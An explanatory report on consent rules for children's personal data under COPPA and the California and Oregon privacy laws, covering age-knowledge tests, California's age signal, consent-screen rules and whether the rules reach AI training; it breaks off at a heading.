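# Consent rules for children's personal data in California and Oregon, and whether they cover AI training

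## Which laws protect children's personal data, and whom do they bind?

No single law governs children's personal data in the United States. Congress has passed laws on particular kinds of records, such as medical and school files, and on young children's privacy online, but it has never passed a general privacy statute. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) and a rule written under it by the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, protect children under 13 online. Beyond these federal laws, a child's protection depends largely on the state where the child lives.

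California and Oregon each have a consumer privacy law that gives residents rights over the data companies hold about them. California's is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), which voters amended in 2020. Oregon's is the Oregon Consumer Privacy Act (OCPA), in force since July 2024. Both have special rules for minors. Under the CCPA, a company may sell the data of a child under 16 only after the child or a parent has agreed. The OCPA has banned such sales since 1 January 2026, even with consent.

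Nearly half the states now have consumer privacy laws, and California was the first to pass one (Solove, 2026, *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*). All of these laws apply to companies based elsewhere that do business in the state or collect data about its residents, so a Texas software firm with users in Portland has to consider Oregon's law.

A federal statute could replace the patchwork of laws, but none is close to passing. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, describes three major attempts: a 2022 bill that came close to passing but stalled, a bipartisan 2024 bill, and the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026. Each met disagreement over how far a national standard should override state laws, some of which are stronger. Bills that cover only minors have advanced further. In June 2026 the House passed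 a bill on privacy and safety for children and teenagers, but key senators had already opposed it as too weak on large technology companies (Law360, *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*). A Senate committee unanimously approved a different bill in August, and the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

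For now, a child's data may fall under COPPA, a state law, both or neither. For example, if a girl of 10 and her brother of 14 use a homework app at home in Portland, COPPA covers the girl's data but not her brother's. The OCPA covers both children's data if the company behind the app is large enough to be subject to it. If the company is too small, COPPA still covers the girl's data, because it has no comparable size test, but neither law covers the boy's.

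### Controllers, processors and third parties

Both state laws attach duties to personal data, which California's statute calls "personal information". Oregon's definition, in Public.Law's *ORS 646A.570 Definitions*, covers any data that someone could reasonably link to a resident, or to a device that one or more members of a household use. The identifier of a tablet that the two children share is therefore personal data, even if the company never learns their names. Both laws exclude deidentified data, which nobody can reasonably trace to a person, and most information that is lawfully public.

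A company's duties over the data depend on its role. The homework company decides to ask for a name and a school year, keep every answer the children type, and use those answers to pick the next exercise. Because it decides why and how to process the data, it is the controller. The CCPA's nearest term is "business", which is narrower because a business must also operate for profit and meet one of the size tests below.

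The homework company rents storage from a cloud firm, which only stores the answers. The cloud firm is a processor, meaning it handles personal data on the controller's behalf. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Privacy Law FAQs for Businesses* distinguish controllers from processors by their authority over the data. A processor may act only at the controller's request and under its direction, and a contract binds it to those instructions. California divides processors into "service providers" and "contractors." Under the statutory definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025), the contract must forbid the vendor to sell or share the data, use it for purposes outside the contract, or use it outside its direct relationship with the business. The contract must also forbid combining the data with data from other sources, with some exceptions.

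Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a vendor without a compliant contract is not a service provider, and giving it the data may count as a sale. A vendor with a compliant contract may use the data internally to build or improve the services it is providing to the business, as long as it does not use the data to perform services for someone else. In the regulations' example, a shipping company may use its clients' address lists to identify faulty addresses, but it may not compile the addresses and sell them to data brokers.

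Suppose the homework company also passes the children's answers to a textbook publisher, which studies them for its own purposes. The publisher is a third party, a recipient that is neither the controller nor its processor. Each state adds its own exclusions. Oregon excludes affiliates, which are companies under common control with the controller or processor, but California's list does not mention them. The category matters because only transfers to third parties can be sales, though not all of them are. California also requires a contract with the third party. The contract must name the specific purposes for which the third party receives the data, and a third party without a contract may not use the data at all.

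A company's role depends on the activity, so one company can hold several roles. The cloud firm is a processor when it stores the children's answers and a controller when it keeps billing records on its own customers. Under California's regulations, a company that provides advertising based on people's activity across different companies' services is always a third party for that work, regardless of the role named in its contract.

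### Opting out and opting in

Most of the state laws follow what Solove describes as a notice-and-choice approach, in which a company announces what it does with personal data and people who dislike it can object. This is an opt-out rule, meaning the practice is lawful until someone objects. In California, for example, companies can sell an adult's data unless the adult opts out through a link on each company's site or sets a browser to send an automatic objection, such as the Global Privacy Control. Under an opt-in rule, the practice is unlawful until the person agrees to it.

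Section 1798.120 of the CCPA, reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*, gives every consumer the right to stop the sale or sharing of their personal data. The CCPA defines "sharing" as passing data to a third party for advertising based on a consumer's activity across different companies' services, whether or not money changes hands. The section makes an exception for consumers under 16, whose data a business may not sell or share without prior authorization if it knows their age or willfully disregards it.

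The usual argument for treating children differently is that an opt-out demands too much of them. To use one, people have to find out that a company sells their data, understand why that might matter, and then object, often company by company. Legislatures have been willing to leave this to adults, though it is doubtful that many manage it, and the arrangement spares companies from asking permission for every routine transfer. A 10-year-old can hardly be expected to do the same. An opt-in rule makes the company responsible for asking and for getting a real answer. In California, accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and neither does agreement that a company obtains through a manipulative design.

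An opt-in rule still leaves the decision to someone who may be a hurried parent or a 14-year-old who wants to get into the app. Oregon's ban on sales removes that decision, but it also prevents families from permitting a particular sale they don't object to.

The table shows the basic rules by age. The entries for California and Oregon concern the sale of data unless otherwise noted, and the stricter state rules on sale depend on what the company knows about the user's age.

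| Age | California (CCPA) | Oregon (OCPA) | COPPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | Parent must opt in | Banned; other processing needs consent | Parent's consent before collection |
| 13 to 15 | Minor must opt in | Banned | Not covered |
| 16 to 17 | Opt-out, as for adults | Opt-out, as for adults | Not covered |

Both states' rules change at age 13, which matches COPPA's age limit, and again at 16, a threshold the states set themselves. For the sale of data, both states treat a 17-year-old as an adult.

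### Which companies are large enough

Doing business in California does not by itself bring a company under the CCPA. The company must operate for profit, decide why and how it processes the personal data of Californians, and meet at least one of three tests. The current figures, from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, are these:

- gross annual revenue above $26.625 million in the preceding calendar year;
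- buying, selling or sharing the personal data of 100,000 or more California residents or households;
- earning half or more of annual revenue from selling or sharing such data.

The revenue threshold was originally $25 million. Under the provision, as reproduced by the online statute collection Counsel Stack, the agency adjusts it on 1 January of every odd-numbered year, so a new figure is due on 1 January 2027. The law also covers certain other companies, including joint ventures of covered businesses and firms that volunteer to be bound.

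Oregon's test has no minimum revenue. Under its scope provision, reproduced by Counsel Stack, the OCPA applies to anyone who does business in the state or offers products or services to its residents and who, in a calendar year, controls or processes the personal data of 100,000 or more consumers. Data handled solely to complete a payment does not count toward that number. The threshold drops to 25,000 consumers for a company that gets 25 percent or more of its gross revenue from selling personal data. The state's guidance gives this figure as "over 25%," but the statute controls where the two differ. The law also covers carmakers of any size that handle data from people's use of their vehicles. The Oregon Department of Justice says it may count the consumers of a parent company and its subsidiaries together, depending on how data and decisions flow between them.

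A company can be covered by one state's law but not the other's. Suppose the homework app has 150,000 users in each state and annual revenue of $4 million, carries no advertising, and doesn't buy or sell data. Oregon's OCPA applies because the app holds the data of at least 100,000 consumers. California's CCPA does not, because its 100,000 threshold counts only people whose data the company buys, sells or shares. If the company then lets an advertising network follow its California users across other apps, it is sharing their data, and the CCPA applies too. A publisher with revenue of $40 million and 20,000 users in each state is covered by the CCPA but not the OCPA, unless it also handles the data of enough other Oregon consumers to reach an OCPA threshold.

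Neither law has a lower threshold for companies that deal with children, and a child counts as one consumer, like an adult. A firm with revenue of $4 million that earns a third of its income by selling the data of 30,000 Californian children meets none of California's three tests, so the opt-in rule does not bind it. The OCPA would cover the same firm if those children lived in Oregon.

### Nonprofits, schools and public bodies

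The CCPA generally applies only to companies run for profit, so it excludes most charities and all government agencies, which the regulations call "nonbusinesses". It may still cover a nonprofit that controls, or is controlled by, a covered business, shares its branding and receives personal data from it. The definition extends to "any entity" in that position, which on a plain reading includes a nonprofit.

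Oregon's law has no general exemption for nonprofits. Among nonprofits, it exempts only organizations that exist to detect insurance fraud and the noncommercial activity of those that supply programs to radio or television networks. A tutoring charity with 100,000 Oregon consumers would therefore have to comply, while the CCPA ordinarily would not apply to the same charity in California. Oregon also exempts public bodies, including public school districts.

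For schools, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal law on student records, is also relevant. The OCPA does not apply to information collected, processed, sold or disclosed under and in accordance with FERPA. If a private school in Oregon were ever large enough to meet the OCPA's threshold, the state law could therefore cover data such as a mailing list of prospective families but not the school's student records.

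A school's exemption does not automatically extend to its suppliers. Suppose a public school district in Oakland buys the homework app for its pupils. The district is not a business, but under California's regulations the app's company must still answer a pupil's CCPA request if the company is itself a business. That depends partly on who determines the purposes and means of processing. On one reading of the definition, a company that only carries out the district's instructions does not determine them, so it is not acting as a business for the pupils' data. Once it uses the pupils' answers for its own product, it does determine them, and the CCPA applies if it also meets a size test. Similarly, under Oregon's guidance, a company that works for an exempt body may still be subject to the state's law if it meets the definition of a controller or also processes data for controllers that are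 not exempt.

### How personal data enters an AI model

In its ordinary business, the homework company might collect the children's answers and their questions to its chatbot, then use them to train an AI model. During training, software runs through this material many times and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its predictions fit the examples better. The finished model does not store the answers as separate records, though it can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. The company may then use the model in the app, keep the answers to train the next model, or pass the data or the model to somebody else. Oregon's definition of processing covers collecting, using, storing, analyzing and disclosing personal data. By its wording, it includes each of these steps as long as the material remains personal data. California's definition of personal information goes further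 by listing, among the formats it can take, "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

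## When does a company count as knowing that a user is a child?

A company can collect a child's answers, sell them or train a model on them without learning that a child wrote them. Whether the rules for children apply depends largely on what the company knows about the user's age. The three laws use different tests for this knowledge, and Oregon uses two in a single section.

California's opt-in rule applies once a business has actual knowledge that a person is under 16. A business that willfully disregards a person's age counts as having actual knowledge. The California Privacy Protection Agency uses the same test for sensitive data, a class with added protection that includes all personal data of people the business knows are under 16.

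The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2008* (2025) bans a company from selling the data of a consumer under 16, or using it for targeted advertising or for profiling behind decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, if the company has actual knowledge of the consumer's age or willfully disregards it. The rule on sensitive data, which in Oregon includes all personal data of children under 13, requires a company to follow COPPA if it "knows the consumer is a child" and does not mention willful disregard. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Privacy Law FAQs for Consumers* also describe this duty as covering someone the business "knows" is under 13.

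The legislature wrote "willful disregard" into the next two paragraphs of the same section, so it probably left the phrase out here on purpose. A stricter reading is possible, because the sensitive-data rule also requires the consumer's own consent, and that requirement applies regardless of what the company knows. Under either reading, a company that willfully disregards an 11-year-old's age still may not sell the child's data, because the ban on sales covers everyone under 16.

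COPPA covers a general-audience service only if its operator has actual knowledge that a user is under 13. It also covers services directed to children under 13, regardless of what their operators know about individual users.

| Rule | Protected age | Test |
|---|---|---|
| California: opt-in before sale or sharing | Under 16 | Actual knowledge or willful disregard |
| California: sensitive data | Under 16 | Actual knowledge or willful disregard |
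| Oregon: bans on sale, targeted advertising and some profiling | Under 16 | Actual knowledge or willful disregard |
| Oregon: children's data as sensitive data | Under 13 | The company "knows the consumer is a child" |
| COPPA: general-audience services | Under 13 | Actual knowledge |
| COPPA: services directed to children | Under 13 | The nature and audience of the service |

Neither California's regulations nor Oregon's bill defines willful disregard. COPPA's rule does not define actual knowledge, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has filled much of that gap with guidance. A court applying state law might consult that guidance but would not have to follow it.

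### Services directed to children

*§ 312.2 Definitions*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists what the FTC considers in deciding whether a service is directed to children, including its subject matter, animated characters, music, the age of its models and the advertising on it. The FTC also considers evidence of the actual and intended audience, such as marketing plans, user reviews and the ages of people who use similar services. No single factor is decisive. According to FTC staff in *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide*, a service does not become child-directed just because some children use it, but it can be child-directed even if its terms of service prohibit children.

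If children are a service's primary audience, the operator has to treat every visitor as a child and cannot use an age question to sort them. A service that targets children but has a different primary audience is a "mixed audience" service. Its operator may ask visitors' ages before collecting other personal data and apply COPPA only to those who identify themselves as under 13, but it may not block them from the service, as the operator of a general-audience service may.

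The homework app would probably be a mixed-audience service if it were made mainly for teenagers but also marketed to younger pupils. The company could then apply COPPA's protections to the 10-year-old girl and not to her 14-year-old brother. If the app were made mainly for primary schools, the company would have to apply them to both children.

California's opt-in and Oregon's bans have no equivalent test. Cartoon characters and advertisements aimed at children do not by themselves trigger either state's rules. On one reading, though, they could help a regulator show that a company willfully disregarded its users' ages.

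### What counts as knowledge in practice

A typed birth date is the easiest case. Under the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* guidance, an operator that asks for a date of birth and receives one suggesting that the user is under 13 has actual knowledge. The state tests should give the same result, since a company that has recorded a birth date knows it in the ordinary sense of the word. A date showing that the user is 14 does not trigger COPPA, but it is enough to trigger both states' rules on selling personal data.

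Children can type a false birth date, but FTC staff say a general-audience operator may rely on it if the operator asks for age neutrally. A form that lets users enter any month and year of birth is neutral. A menu that offers only birth years that would make the user 13 or older is not, and neither is a checkbox beside "I am over 12 years old". If a parent later tells the company the child's real age, the company has actual knowledge from then on.

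The state laws contain no such assurance, although a company that asks users' ages neutrally and has no contrary evidence does not seem to be disregarding anything. The laws do not specify whether asking only if a user is 13 or older amounts to willful disregard. That question is enough for COPPA, but the company cannot use the answer to tell a 14-year-old from an adult.

The FTC's guidance is more cautious about school grades in profiles. An operator "may" have actual knowledge if it asks what grade a user is in. A fifth-grader is usually 10 or 11, which is below every age threshold. Tenth grade includes both 15- and 16-year-olds, so the grade alone does not show whether the state rules apply. It also matters whether anyone at the company is aware of the information. If a girl mentions her elementary school in a forum post that no employee reads, FTC staff think the operator may not have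 actual knowledge, but monitoring the forum could change that. The homework company asks every pupil for a school year, so it could hardly argue that it was unaware of the information.

Software can also predict a user's age from a face or from behavior. The FTC's February 2026 COPPA enforcement policy statement counts tools that estimate or infer age as forms of age verification, and says that a general-audience operator has actual knowledge if an age-verification tool identifies a user as 11. Together, these passages imply that a prediction can give an operator actual knowledge under COPPA, but they do not settle whether, for example, a reported 60 percent chance that the user is under 13 is enough. The state statutes do not address predictions. Even so, a company that put a user in a marketing segment for ages 13 to 15 and then sold the data as an adult's would be an obvious candidate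 for willful disregard.

COPPA does not require a general-audience operator to investigate its users' ages. If the operator never asks and nothing else reveals that a visitor is a child, it has no COPPA duties toward that visitor. An operator of a child-directed service has those duties even if it never asks.

State law leaves open whether a company willfully disregards a user's age by refusing to find it out. On a narrow reading, a company can disregard only evidence it already has, such as a parent's complaint. On a broader reading, refusing to find out also counts as disregard. Oregon's wording gives the broader reading some support, because it covers a company that "willfully disregards whether" a consumer is under 16. That reading is more persuasive for a product likely to attract children, such as a cartoon game, than for tax software.

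### California's age signal

From 1 January 2027, many app developers in California will no longer be able to avoid the question of whether a user is a child, because the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) requires phones and computers to give apps their users' approximate ages. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in October 2025 and an amendment, AB 1856, on 10 September 2026. This account uses the amended text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026).

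When someone sets up an account on a device, the operating system must ask for the age or birth date of the device's primary user. An adult user or a child's parent enters it, and the system turns it into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. When a user downloads and launches an app, its developer must request this signal from the operating system or the app store. The developer receives the bracket, not the birth date. As the IEEE Standards Association's *California's Online Age Verification Bill* notes, the law does not require anyone to upload an identity document or scan a face, so the signal is only as accurate as what the account holder enters.

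Operating system providers have until 1 July 2027 to offer the age question on devices that people set up before 2027. Developers have the same deadline to request signals for apps already on a device, if they last updated those apps in 2026 or later. The act exempts operating system providers that let anyone copy, modify and redistribute their software.

A developer that receives a signal counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. This also applies on the developer's own website if users can create an account there for the same app. But if the developer's own records contain "clear and convincing" information that the user is a different age, such as an age that a parent entered for a child's profile on a family account, the developer counts as knowing that age instead.

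AB 1856 added this last rule in response to complaints from streaming and video game companies, whose family accounts often serve several people on several devices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026) reports the Motion Picture Association's objection that the original act left developers unsure which age they would be treated as knowing. The committee also proposed extending the signal to browsers and some websites, but legislators dropped that extension before the bill passed.

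Only the state attorney general can sue under the act. Penalties are up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. A developer that makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable under the act for an incorrect signal.

### From the signal to the opt-in

The act does not itself create a consent requirement, according to Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a law firm's guide. It affects consent through the CCPA. Its age brackets change at 13 and 16, the same ages at which California's rule on selling and sharing data changes, and the act requires developers to use the age signal to comply with applicable law.

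Suppose the brother and sister lived in Sacramento and each had a phone. When the boy opens the homework app in 2027, his phone sends the signal for ages 13 to 15. If the company is large enough for the CCPA to apply, it can no longer sell or share his data unless he opts in. His sister's phone sends the signal for under 13, so the company needs a parent's consent to sell or share her data. Without the signals or other evidence of their ages, the company could have treated both children as adults and sold or shared their data until they opted out.

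The act does not mention the CCPA by name, so this link between the two laws is an interpretation, but legislators anticipated it. The California Legislature's *AB 1043* analysis notes that the CCPA's restrictions depend on actual knowledge and that an age signal "could provide that actual knowledge."

Shared devices are a harder case. If the girl uses her mother's tablet, the signal is for an adult, and the act does not make the developer liable when someone other than the primary user uses the device. The CCPA's own test still applies, and the girl's school year is in her profile. It is uncertain whether a school year is "clear and convincing" information, because the examples in the act all involve an age that somebody has supplied.

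The act is a California law, but if a phone in Oregon sent the same age bracket, the developer would have trouble denying actual knowledge under the OCPA.

### Age checks under COPPA

COPPA has required companies to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's photograph, so a company that estimates visitors' ages from photographs may need consent before it can tell which visitors are children. One company asked the FTC for an exception when the agency last amended its rule, but in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the commissioners did not grant it. They also declined to require stronger age checks, citing a lack of evidence about the benefits and burdens. They noted, however, that information from a source other than the child, such as a reliable third-party platform, is not personal information collected from a child. On its face, that would cover an age signal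 based on a parent's entry.

The February 2026 statement largely removes the problem for general-audience and mixed-audience services. The FTC will not bring a COPPA case against an operator for collecting personal data without parental consent solely to determine a user's age. The operator must:

- use the data for nothing else, and delete it promptly afterward;
- give it only to third parties that it has reason to think will protect it, and get their written assurances;
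- explain the practice in its privacy policy and keep the data reasonably secure;
- take reasonable steps to choose a method that is likely to be accurate.

The company must also comply with the rest of COPPA. A company that kept the photographs to train an unrelated AI model would lose the statement's protection. Services aimed primarily at children still have to treat every user as a child.

The statement is a promise about enforcement and does not change the rule. The commissioners approved it 2–0, according to the FTC announcement, and it remains in effect until the agency withdraws it or publishes final amendments on age verification. It does not bind state officials, who can also enforce COPPA.

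### Do these rules make companies collect more data?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, argues that privacy rules for children can reduce privacy overall. In *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, Daly (2026) criticizes a federal bill on this ground because it would protect only minors' information. To treat a 14-year-old differently from an adult, a company has to tell them apart, so it needs information about the adult's age too. EFF objects to AB 1043 partly because it makes all users supply an age. EFF also expects censorship, since knowing that a user is a minor could expose a developer to liability under other laws. In *A.B. 1856*, Alajaji (2026) withdrew EFF's opposition to the amendment after legislators removed websites and browsers from it, but maintained that nobody should have to give or prove an age to use the internet.

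The argument is weaker against the knowledge tests alone. COPPA does not require general-audience services to ask users their age, and neither state's rule on selling data expressly requires an age check. But while it remains unclear whether not asking counts as willful disregard, a cautious company has a reason to ask everyone. AB 1043 goes further by requiring developers to request the age signal.

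Supporters of the signal reply that the alternatives are worse. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out that children can easily lie about their birth date on a form, while identity checks could send sensitive documents to dozens of platforms and exclude teenagers who don't have them. Software that infers age needs a lot of data and is least reliable near the age cutoffs. With a device signal, a parent enters the child's age once and each app receives only an age bracket, which it may not share with others for purposes outside the act. The Reason Foundation's *Examining California's Digital Age Assurance Act* says this approach protects privacy better but has room for improvement.

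Some people in the age-checking industry add that the current tests give companies a reason not to learn a child's age, because doing so lets them avoid the duties that follow. Julie Dawson of Yoti, an age-check company, hopes new FTC rules will begin to undo what she calls the "actual knowledge" paradox (IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*).

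The supporters have a good case that an age bracket reveals less than a passport or a face scan. But they have not answered EFF's complaint that adults must give their ages too. Some children will also go unprotected because nobody checks the age the account holder enters.

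## What consent does California require before a child's data is sold or shared?

Section 1798.120 of California's Civil Code bars a company from selling or sharing the personal data of a user it knows is under 16 until the right person agrees. The California Privacy Protection Agency's current regulations, in force since 1 January 2026, govern how the company must ask for that consent. In the examples below, the brother and sister live in Sacramento and the homework company is large enough for the CCPA to apply.

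### The ban and who can lift it

Subdivision (a) contains the ordinary opt-out rule, and subdivision (c) reverses it for children. In the current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *CCPA/CPRA*, a company may not sell or share a child's data unless someone "has affirmatively authorized" it. So if the company emails the girl's father about selling her answers and he never opens the message, it cannot sell them.

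For a child under 13, the authorization must come from a parent or guardian. At 13, 14 and 15, it must come from the minor, and the statute gives parents no role. By its wording, a mother can neither authorize the sale of her 14-year-old son's answers nor overrule him if he agrees. The wording also suggests that a parent's consent lapses when the child turns 13, because the authorization must then be the child's own. This is an interpretation, but a cautious company would ask the child for authorization at 13.

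The opt-in requirement ends at 16. Subdivision (c) applies when the consumer "is less than 16 years of age", so on its face the company could start selling the boy's data, including answers he typed at 14, on his 16th birthday unless he opts out. Subdivision (d) is probably better read as only enforcing the two earlier rules, though it leaves some room to argue for a later cutoff. It bars a company that has not received consent for a "minor consumer's" data from selling or sharing it until the consumer consents. It does not mention an age, and a 16-year-old is still a minor in the ordinary sense. But if subdivision (d) applied to everyone under 18, it would impose an opt-in for 17-year-olds that subdivision (c) plainly does not.

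The original 2018 act restricted only sales and did not mention sharing, as the older text in Justia's *Section 1798.120* (2020) shows. A company that let an advertising network follow a 12-year-old across apps could therefore argue that it had not sold the child's data. Proposition 24, which voters approved in November 2020, extended the ban to sharing from 1 January 2023, according to the note in Justia's *Consumers' Right to Opt Out of Sale or Sharing of Personal Information* (2022). It also replaced "express authorization" in subdivision (d) with "consent". Under the regulations, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous".

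Under a more recent amendment, a company that takes over another's customer data in a merger or bankruptcy must honor the opt-outs customers gave the previous owner. The amendment does not mention opt-ins, which leaves open whether a "yes" given to the old owner is valid for the new one. If a child never answered either way, there is no opt-out to honor, so the child's protection depends on whether the new owner itself knows the child's age.

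### Checking that the adult is the parent

A company that knows it sells or shares the data of children under 13 must have a reasonable method for determining that the person consenting is the child's parent or guardian. It must document the method and follow it. Section 7070 of the regulations lists six acceptable methods:

- a consent form that the parent signs under penalty of perjury and returns by mail, fax or scan;
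- a payment by card or another online system that notifies the account holder of each transaction;
- a call to a toll-free number with trained staff;
- a video conference with trained staff;
- a conversation with trained staff in person;
- a check of government identification against a database, after which the company promptly deletes the identification.

The list is not exhaustive, and none of these methods proves parenthood. A credit card could belong to an aunt, and a driver's license identifies an adult but doesn't show that they are the child's parent. The method only has to be "reasonably calculated" to reach the parent.

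The methods also differ in cost. The card method applies only "in connection with a monetary transaction", so a free app cannot use it just by asking for a card number. Phone and video checks need staff. If an app earns very little from each child's data, asking for consent may cost more than the consent is worth, and the opt-in rule then works much like a ban on selling or sharing that data.

This consent is in addition to any consent COPPA requires. If the girl's father has already agreed under COPPA to the collection of her answers, the company still needs his consent under the CCPA before it sells them. Once he consents, the company must tell him that he can opt out on her behalf and how to do so. The same kind of check applies when a parent asks to see, correct or delete the data of a child under 13, so a parent who cannot pass it cannot use those rights or give consent.

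Parents can check a company's privacy policy, which must state whether the company knows that it sells or shares the data of children under 16. If the company does sell or share this data knowingly, the policy must also describe the opt-in process for each age group.

### The teenager's two steps

For minors aged 13 to 15, section 7071 requires companies to have a reasonable opt-in process under the rules in section 7028. The teenager must first clearly request to opt in and then separately confirm the choice. The company does not have to check the teenager's identity or contact a parent. After the opt-in, it must tell the teenager about the right to opt out at any time and how to use it.

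The two steps in section 7028 may also apply to parents. The section covers "requests to opt-in" to sale or sharing, and the regulations define such a request to include consent by the parent of a child under 13. If so, the girl's father also has to confirm his choice. However, section 7028 was written mainly for people who have opted out and then change their minds, and section 7070 does not refer to it.

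### What a valid consent screen looks like

Section 7004 sets rules for the screens on which companies ask for consent, whatever the user's age. The language must be easy to understand, and refusing must not take longer or be harder than agreeing. The agency uses the term "dark pattern" for a screen that substantially impairs a person's choice.

Suppose the boy opens the app and sees a pop-up about keeping homework help free. A large green button reads "Yes, sell my answers" and a small gray one reads "Ask me later". A clock counts down to the end of a discount, but the discount doesn't end when the clock runs out. If he closes the window, the app records a yes. This screen breaks at least four rules because it has no option to decline, makes "yes" more prominent than the alternative, creates false urgency, and treats closing the pop-up as consent.

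A compliant version could ask one plain question, "May we sell your homework answers to textbook publishers?" A line below it explains that the app works the same either way, and the "Yes" and "No" buttons are the same size and color. "No" takes the boy straight back to his homework. "Yes" leads to a second screen that repeats what he is agreeing to, with equally prominent buttons to confirm or cancel. If he confirms, the app shows him where to opt out later, which must not take more steps than opting in did.

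Agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent, so every sale that follows is unlawful. If a company knows that a screen impairs people's choices and leaves it unchanged, the screen is a dark pattern even if the company did not intend that effect.

Common practice can fall far short of this standard. Revealing Reality's *Children's Data Lives*, a study for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, examined the games that 30 British children were playing. One 14-year-old had HexaAway, a block-matching game, on her phone. She could agree to share data with 305 partners by pressing one button, but to refuse she would have had to reject the options one at a time. California's regulations give a very similar banner, with "Accept All" beside "Preferences", as an example of an unequal choice.

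The regulations also forbid bundling. Their example is an app that needs the user's location to find nearby gas prices. The app may not make people agree, as part of the same choice, to the sale of their location to data brokers. By the same logic, the homework company can't offer a single choice that covers both using the boy's answers to pick his next exercise and selling them.

The law is less clear about what the company may offer in return for consent. The CCPA allows financial incentives for the sale of data if their value is reasonably related to the value of the data, and the company may not select the offer by default or display it more prominently than the option to refuse. The three sections on minors do not forbid such offers to children. A free month of the premium app might therefore be lawful, even though children seem to respond to rewards without much weighing of the choice.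 The ICO's *Children's Data Lives* (2025), from the previous year of the same research, described platforms that gave children game currency or character outfits for watching advertisements or sharing personal details. The researchers thought such rewards made sharing feel routine and consent less informed.

### What the consent does not cover

Section 1798.120 requires opt-in consent only for selling or sharing a child's data, not for collecting it, keeping it or using it for the company's own purposes. If the homework company trains its own AI model on the boy's answers and gives them to no third party, this section does not require his consent. Other rules may still restrict the training, including the CCPA's limits on secondary use and its protection of sensitive data, which includes the data of known under-16s. For his sister, COPPA separately requires a parent's consent before collection.

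California legislators tried to close this gap with a bill in 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1949* (2024), the bill would have required companies to get consent before collecting, using or disclosing the data of anyone under 18, with a parent consenting for a child under 13. It would also have removed the actual-knowledge test from the rule on sale and sharing. Its author, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, argued that existing law did too little to stop companies that didn't sell children's data from exploiting it. Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsored the bill.

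The advocacy group Oakland Privacy did not oppose opt-ins in general, but it raised an objection about older teenagers. It doubted that a young adult applying to college presented the same problem as a 14-year-old trying to get on Instagram. It feared that the higher age limit and the change to the knowledge test would together make ordinary websites harder to use for people a few months short of voting age.

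The bill would have raised the opt-in age from 16 to 18, according to Hunton's *California State Legislature Passes Children's Privacy Amendments to the CCPA* (2024). The Assembly passed it on 29 August 2024, after the Senate had approved it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, according to an update to TrueVault's *Broader Protections for Kids Under New CCPA Amendment* (2024). The opt-in still stops at 16 and still covers only sale and sharing.

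### Can a 13-year-old give meaningful consent?

Research on medical consent gives some reason to think that California's threshold of 13 is cautious. *Consent to research participation* gave German pupils aged 10 to 16 a consent form for an imaginary drug trial. Most understood that they could refuse or withdraw, that the trial would test a new medicine, and that chance would determine who received it and who received a placebo. The study also cites earlier work with a standard competence test, which found that children are likely to be able to consent to research from about the age of 11.

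But consent to a drug trial is a poor model for consent given in a pop-up. The pupils had a form that described one study with a stated purpose. A teenager who agrees to the sale of his data is agreeing to its use by companies he has never heard of, some of which may not have decided what to do with it. In *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies* (2025), adolescents objected to feeling that their privacy was invaded but admitted they were unsure how anyone could misuse their data.

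Teenagers may also understand the implications of sharing data less well than adults and trust data protections more. Yap, Skeggs and colleagues (2025) studied whether young people would give researchers copies of their social media data. In *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents*, they note that adolescents may understand the long-term implications of sharing data less well than older people. *Perceived Sensitivity of Sensor-Based Digital Health Data*, based on interviews with 20 adolescents and 20 caregivers, found that the adolescents trusted existing data protections more and that most caregivers were less willing to share data outside the clinic. Both studies concern health or research data, so they are only indirect evidence about commercial sales.

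The ICO's research is closer to the situation that California regulates, and its findings are discouraging. Children in the 2025 study treated data agreements as "a step, not a decision". A 15-year-old said he always accepted cookies "because it gets in my way". Another 15-year-old assumed companies wrote a load of rubbish and put in one thing to stop people suing them. Clearer and more playful notices did not lead to meaningful consent either. In the following year's study, an eight-year-old who had pressed "consent" in a football referee game guessed the word meant "close". In California, his tap would not count as consent because a child under 13 cannot give the authorization, but the 15-year-olds' would count if the company had followed the rules.

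A London School of Economics blog post attributes children's poor understanding largely to the setting. It argues that this does not necessarily reflect a lack of interest or ability, because companies write for children in complex language and then offer a take-it-or-leave-it choice. This would explain how the same 14-year-old could understand a consent form for a drug trial but agree to a data sale without scrutiny. California's rules address part of this problem by requiring plain language and a real option to refuse, but they can't ensure that a teenager in a hurry reads the request.

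### Would parents decide better?

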